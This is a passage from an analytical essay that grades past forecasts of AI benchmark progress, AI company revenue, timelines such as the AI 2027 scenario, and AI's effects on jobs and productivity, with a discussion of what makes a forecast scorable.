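The same people did worse on questions that weren't about tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue (roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

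Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by saying 50% each time.

Ajeya Cotra, who placed third among the 421, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that people usually assume the opposite about AI forecasters.

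### The expert panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, includes more skeptics. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared some of its forecasts for the end of 2026 with results as of October. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most members' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

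On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average. AI reached 53% a year before that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on the test's hard problems by 2030.

Most members also expected the best models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and AI passed that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and they had reached $100 billion by July.

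Checking forecasts before their deadline favors the conclusion that people were too cautious. By July, a forecast of $90 billion for December was clearly too low, but it was too early to tell whether Todd's own forecast of $225 billion was too high. The FrontierMath and programming results are still strong evidence that forecasters were too cautious, because the scores exceeded the forecasts by so much.

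Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he predicted something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. On a test whose scores follow an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few such steps from mastering the test.

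### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. It asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", regardless of whether anyone uses them. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* provides the respondent numbers below, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the dates.

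| Survey | Respondents | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by one year over the first six years, then by 13 years over the following year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers apparently had not expected anything like these systems so soon. Their forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks included in both later surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

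The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, half of the researchers gave the year when they thought the chance would reach 50%, and their answers averaged 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for certain fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. Researchers gave a date of 2116 when asked when machines could do every occupation, which sounds nearly the same as every task. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts have to use judgment both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

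Nobody can score the forecasts of human-level AI yet, but the forecasts for one task can be checked. The 2023 survey asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050. According to Todd, researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 24 years before the first date and 28 before the second.

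A 50% date is the year by which a forecaster thinks something is as likely as not to have happened, so it is fairer to judge the researchers by the chance they gave to a solution by 2026. If someone with a median of 27 years thinks a solution is equally likely in each year until it comes, they give it about a 7% chance of coming within three years, which earns a Brier score of 0.86. Todd's own estimate was also 7%, for a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy".

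The researchers also got the order of events wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to take 17 years to become able to wire a new home, and a decade longer to solve a famous mathematical problem. In between, they expected it to take 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and 22 to prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish. AI has since solved a famous mathematical problem, but nobody has yet shown a robot that can wire a house.

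### Grading *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but each thought a later date was more likely than an earlier one.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means that six months of predicted progress took a year. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

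- **Software tests were slow.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue was slightly fast.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Company value was slow.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Time horizons depend on the comparison.** They grew at 104% of the pace in the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace in a graph that its creators had published with an error.

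The 65% figure is an average across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which would then count for almost half of the grade. The graders are also judging their own work, although they published their calculations.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates for the main milestones later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change.

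The latest update, on November 10, was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8), which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They all now think that AI that can replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

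The new grade is based on much narrower evidence than the old one, because it measures only how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, that was one of the areas where reality lagged behind the scenario. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and the same conversion would put AI's contribution between about 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. Revenue supports the claim that the scenario was not too fast in every respect. According to Todd, *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

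### Claims that progress had stalled

While some forecasters were predicting superhuman AI, others thought progress was ending. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) recall in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that many people were debating at the end of 2024 whether AI was "hitting a wall". OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, while their survey was still open. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25% by OpenAI's measurement, or about 19% by Epoch AI's. The median forecast of the best score at the end of 2025 was too low before the announcement and slightly too high afterward, so forecasters may have overreacted.

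The claim was partly right about training larger models. Gains from that method alone did slow down, as OpenAI's perplexity figures show. The AI Futures Project's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, was that no leading company had done a much larger training run in the year after GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. The mistake was to assume that no other method would take over, as training models to reason soon did.

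After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, some commentators again concluded that AI was stalling. By November 2026, the time horizon of leading models was roughly eleven times as long as GPT-5's.

Most predictions of a plateau can't receive a Brier score, because they give neither a measure nor a deadline. The S-curve of Ge and colleagues is an exception, and METR's November results count against it. Still, a few failed predictions don't show that the next one will fail, because forecasts that extend a trend are right until the trend breaks.

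### Do the errors run in one direction?

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. The main exceptions are people who already expected rapid progress. AI Digest's respondents were about right on average, and *AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would improve on software tests.

Forecasts of practical uses seem to err the other way, by overestimating AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts, of which five had been settled by September. Only the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four wrongly predicted that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025, that agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would become smarter than any human. If one person had made all five predictions with complete certainty, their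 Brier score would be 0.80, about as bad as the superforecasters' 0.82 on the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament.

However, the Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than the average. The State of AI Report, which makes about ten predictions each year and grades them itself, has a less selective and more balanced record. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as successes, 13 as partial successes and 23 as failures. These forecasts cover business and politics as well as abilities, and they don't include probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a 48% success rate is good. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from an influential 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It finds that three are on track, four are unresolved, and one, that freely available models would fade, is clearly wrong.

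Forecasters tend to underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate how soon it will have practical uses. The usual example of a late practical use is self-driving cars, which are still limited in where they can go. Revenue is a large exception, since it reflects practical uses that customers pay for, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. LEAP's members also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%.

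The evidence suggests that forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much of it people would buy, while well-known predictions that it would soon replace a whole occupation have come too early. A customer can start paying for a chatbot in a minute, but replacing a radiologist requires AI to do every essential part of the job reliably, including the parts no test covers.

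Todd found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists was due to come true by 2021, so its delay is already much longer.

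## How accurate have forecasts of economic impact been?

Because Hinton gave a date, anyone could check his forecast in 2021. Many forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have no deadline. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* quotes Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, as saying that AI "will eliminate jobs", which would be true even if very few jobs were lost. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 6 to 7% of US workers, or about 11 million jobs, over the long term.

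Other forecasts apply only if a condition is met. Goldman's forecast of 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year covers the decade after "widespread adoption", so if the gains don't arrive, a defender can say adoption isn't widespread yet. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100, but only if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. If nobody does, their forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

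Nobody can observe the economy as it would have been without AI, so even a dated, unconditional forecast of AI's effect needs an assumed baseline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8, reports that US labor productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is 0.8 percentage points faster than in the 12 years before, but only 0.1 points faster than the average since 1947. Whether an analyst finds a sizable pickup or almost none therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

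The cause of any pickup can also be disputed. The current one began before most people used AI, and Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* suggests that firms invested in labor-saving technology because they were short of workers.

Studies of jobs have the same difficulty. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell in Denmark as well as in the United States, but the Danish declines were not strongly linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted AI.

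### How many years of data would it take?

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a small boost is almost impossible to see. *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026) notes that it has ranged from -2% to 7%, with an average of just over 2%. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) found that its standard deviation is roughly 1.5 percentage points, about as large as the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s.

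Suppose AI adds b points to growth every year, and each year's random variation is independent of the last. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n. Statisticians usually want an effect to be about two standard errors from zero before they call it real, which requires

n = (2 × 1.5 / b)²

| Forecast | Boost, points a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | 4 |
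| US executives, for their own firms | 0.75 | 16 |
| CBO, 2026 | 0.1 | 900 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | More than 1,800 |

Testing Acemoglu's forecast this way would take roughly 1,750 years. His figure is for total factor productivity (TFP). The equivalent boost to labor productivity is about 0.1 percentage points, which would still take about 900 years to test.

These are minimums because the formula assumes that statisticians know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If they have to estimate that from an equally long earlier period, the number of years doubles. It roughly doubles again if they want an 80% chance of detecting the boost instead of a 50% chance. The four years for Goldman's forecast then become about 16, longer than the decade the forecast covers.

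The pickup since 2019 also falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference of 0.8 points over almost seven years is about 1.4 standard errors, and random variation alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

Forecasters can learn more, and sooner, by checking a forecast's inputs. Acemoglu's assumptions about how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each already look low compared with workers' reports. Economists can also compare firms or industries that use AI heavily with those that don't.

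In March 2026, Goldman's economists found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. Companies that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks, mainly customer support and software development, reported a median gain of around 30%. But only 10% of S&P 500 management teams gave such a figure, and they probably had better results than the rest.

### The 47% of jobs at risk

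In the most famous forecast of automation, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers.

In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) reconstruct how Frey and Osborne got the 47% figure. At an Oxford workshop in 2013, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning experts considered 70 occupations and judged that computers could do all the tasks in 37 of them. Frey and Osborne then chose nine characteristics that they thought made a job hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 judgments and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. An occupation counted as high risk if its probability was at least 70%, and all its workers counted toward the 47%.

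Frey and Osborne said they were estimating what computers could do "over some unspecified number of years" and made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But they also wrote that the high-risk occupations were likely to be replaced "relatively soon", and readers usually took the period to be 10 to 20 years, ending between 2023 and 2033.

Many people treated the figure as a forecast of job losses. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a prediction that 47% of US jobs "could be lost". The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines* traces years of headlines about massive job losses mostly to this one study. Critics made the same mistake, and ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) declared the forecast a failure before ten years had passed.

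In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey later responded to a rival University of Mannheim estimate that only 9% of jobs were exposed to automation. Employment data can't show which estimate is right, because both concern what machines could do.

Coelli and Borland tested whether the riskier occupations did worse than the others from 2013 to 2018. They found that the risk scores gave no useful information beyond what economists already knew from whether a job was routine. They also criticized the workshop's original judgments, such as labeling accountants and auditors as fully automatable although their work includes giving advice and interviewing staff. ITIF found that occupations with higher scores were only slightly more likely to lose jobs.

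In a later check covering 2019 to 2024, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) matched 70 occupations to their risk scores. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, while low-risk occupations did better. Some high-risk predictions look very accurate. The number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of switchboard operators by 47%.

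The high-risk average also depends heavily on one tiny occupation, fashion models. Their employment rose by 131%, although Frey and Osborne gave them a 98% chance of automation. Without them, the average would be about -6%, the same as for moderate risk. The 70 occupations aren't a representative sample either, because they come from lists of the jobs where Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, is most and least useful.

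A forecaster who had used those lists to predict job losses would have done even worse. Employment grew by 4% in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and fell by about 1% in those where it was least useful. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

Frey and Osborne's scores identified some declining occupations but poorly predicted how many jobs would disappear. The 47% figure can't be tested for accuracy as an estimate of what is technically possible.

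### Radiologists and knowledge workers

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The five-year period ended in 2021, and the ten-year period ends in 2026.

Software can match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding a particular abnormality on a scan. But hospitals still need radiologists, and US programs offered a record number of training positions in 2025, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Hinton forecast how well a machine would read images, then drew a conclusion about a job that also involves choosing scans, talking to other doctors and taking responsibility for the diagnosis.

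The consultancy McKinsey made a much larger forecast in *Disruptive Technologies* (2013). It estimated that by 2025, software could do knowledge work equal to the output of 110 to 140 million full-time workers worldwide, worth $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year.

The actual effect was probably far smaller than McKinsey estimated. Americans said generative AI saved them 2.2% of their work hours in 2026, equivalent to about 3.5 million full-time workers. For McKinsey's lower figure to be right, the rest of the world would have to save about 30 times as much work as Americans did. The comparison is rough because McKinsey included other kinds of software. McKinsey also called its figure a potential impact, so nobody can prove it wrong.

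### The record of official forecasts

Economists have also been slow to recognize changes in productivity growth. CBO (2023) identifies three such changes since the Second World War. Productivity growth slowed in 1974, sped up in 1997 and slowed again in 2006, and each change led to errors in forecasts of economic growth.

Edge and colleagues collected the estimates of long-run productivity growth that forecasters published during the 1990s boom. The table below shows some of them, in percent a year. The Council of Economic Advisers works for the president. The last column is the average from a survey of private forecasters.

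| Published at the start of | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Forecasters were slightly lowering their estimates as the boom began. They didn't raise them sharply until 2000, and they lowered them again after the 2001 recession, although the boom continued for several more years. Forecasters took even longer to recognize the slowdown of the 1970s. The Council cut its estimate from 2.8% to 2.4% in 1974 but didn't reach 1.5%, about the actual rate, until 1979.

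The same thing happened after the boom ended. New York Fed president Williams says professional forecasters took several years to fully recognize the slowdown that began in the mid-2000s. Growth averaged 1.4% a year from 2006 through 2022, so CBO's 2004 estimate of 2.2%, if left unchanged, would have been about 0.8 points a year too high. CBO says the reasons for the slowdown are still not fully understood.

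Williams calls this the "recognition problem" and doesn't think it shows a lack of imagination. A simple rule reproduces the forecasters' estimates remarkably well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth - old estimate)

Forecasters in effect treat almost nine tenths of any surprise as noise. If the true trend jumped from 1.5% to 3%, forecasters following this rule would on average estimate it at 2.2% after five years and 2.6% after ten, which is about as long as the last boom lasted. Someone who reacted faster would have recognized that boom sooner but would also have announced booms that never came. Edge and colleagues found that the best amount to adjust an estimate after a surprise is very uncertain.

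In his May 2026 speech, Williams declined to speculate about AI, but his argument applies to any claim that AI's productivity gains have or haven't begun. If the gains began in 2025, most forecasters would not yet be sure, and a temporary surge in growth that year would look much the same.

Revisions to the productivity data make the problem worse. In November, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported 2.1% growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026. A month later, BLS raised that figure to 2.4% and the quarter's annualized growth from 3.6% to 4.9%. In March, BLS had already revised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. Each of these revisions is larger than the yearly boost that Acemoglu or CBO expects from AI.

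Statisticians also sometimes change how they measure GDP. In 1999, they began to treat business spending on software as investment and changed how they measured some prices. Largely as a result, they raised their estimate of annual GDP growth from 1992 to 1998 by 0.4 percentage points. A similar change for AI could make a failed forecast correct.

CBO's two-year forecasts of economic growth have had a typical error of 1.3 percentage points, with larger errors around recessions. Private forecasters have been about as accurate, and the White House has been equally or slightly less accurate. Forecasts of AI's effect on GDP have to start from a baseline with errors of this size.

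### Checking the forecasts of 2023 to 2025

Most of the recent forecasts of AI's economic effects are for dates that have not yet passed. The table below compares some of these forecasts with the evidence as of early December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50% of workers use generative AI (Penn Wharton) | End of the first decade of use | 45% in May 2026 | Met early |
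| AI investment reaches about 2% of GDP (Goldman Sachs) | 2027–2028 | About 2% in 2026, if all the spending is in the United States | Probably met early |
| Agents join the workforce and change companies' output (Altman) | 2025 | 89% of executives reported no effect of AI on productivity | Missed |
| AI has a measurable effect on US GDP (Goldman Sachs) | From 2027 | No clear effect apart from investment | Not yet due |
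| Unemployment reaches 10 to 20% (Amodei) | Mid-2030 | 4.0% in November 2026 | Not yet due |
| TFP rises by no more than 0.7% (Acemoglu) | 2034 | Workers' reported time savings imply about 1.3% | Not yet due; untestable from national data |
| GDP is 1.5% higher (Penn Wharton) | 2035 | Too small to detect | Not yet due; hard to test |
| Productivity grows 1.5 points faster (Goldman Sachs) | The decade after widespread adoption | No agreed starting date | Untestable as stated |

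Forecasters underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI and how much companies would invest in it. If adoption keeps rising, Penn Wharton's range will be too low. Altman's forecast was more accurate for software, where agents spread quickly, than for the economy as a whole. He said only that agents "may" join the workforce, so calling the forecast a miss is somewhat harsh.

In the most dramatic forecast in the table, Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. HRD America reported that the rate was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when he spoke. A steady rise to 10% by mid-2030 would already have brought it close to 6%.

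This is evidence against a gradual rise but not against a sudden one. To reach 10% in time, unemployment would have to rise by about 1.7 points a year. It has risen faster than that in recessions, so a high rate in 2030 wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible. AI could also displace many people without raising unemployment much, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected this.

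Amodei gave no probability either. A claim that something could happen isn't wrong if it doesn't happen, and it can't be given a Brier score.

### What would make a forecast scorable?

For others to score a forecast, it must include a published statistic, a date, and a probability or range. It must also specify which release of the statistic counts, since later revisions could change the result. A conditional forecast also needs a test for whether the condition has been met. Goldman could provide one by defining widespread adoption as AI use by half of all firms in the Census Bureau's survey.

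A forecaster might give a 30% chance that US labor productivity will grow by more than 2.5% a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, according to the first BLS release that covers the whole period.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* comes closest to meeting these requirements. It includes dated forecasts, ranges and probabilities, and provides for an expert panel to judge which of its three scenarios came about.

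But only one of the scenarios can happen, so nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the other two. Even the forecast for the scenario that does happen will be hard to judge by 2030. If GDP growth is about as noisy as productivity growth, five years of data can barely distinguish the 3.3% that economists expected with rapid progress from the 2.0% they expected with slow progress.

People can check CBO's official forecast sooner. It expects growth to average 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, partly because of generative AI. The figure also includes the effects of the 2025 tax law on investment and the labor supply. If growth is 2.5%, economists won't know from the total whether CBO underestimated AI or something else.

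Bets also have clear terms. Like Moll and MacAskill, Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon have made one, registered on the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from early 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.3% so far, so Gordon will probably win only if it averages less than roughly 0.7% a year for the rest of the decade. But much of Brynjolfsson's lead comes from growth before ChatGPT's release, and he could win even if AI contributed very little.

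People do publish economic forecasts that can be scored, but these don't isolate AI's contribution. A forecaster could come closer to isolating it by predicting how much faster productivity will grow by 2030 in the industries that use AI most than in those that use it least. Goldman's economists already look for a relationship of this kind, so they could state in advance how large they expect it to be. This difference in growth would not equal AI's effect on the whole economy, because industries also differ in other ways and gains in one can spread to others. But economists could compare many industries instead of relying on a single national total, and they would have a result within years instead of centuries.
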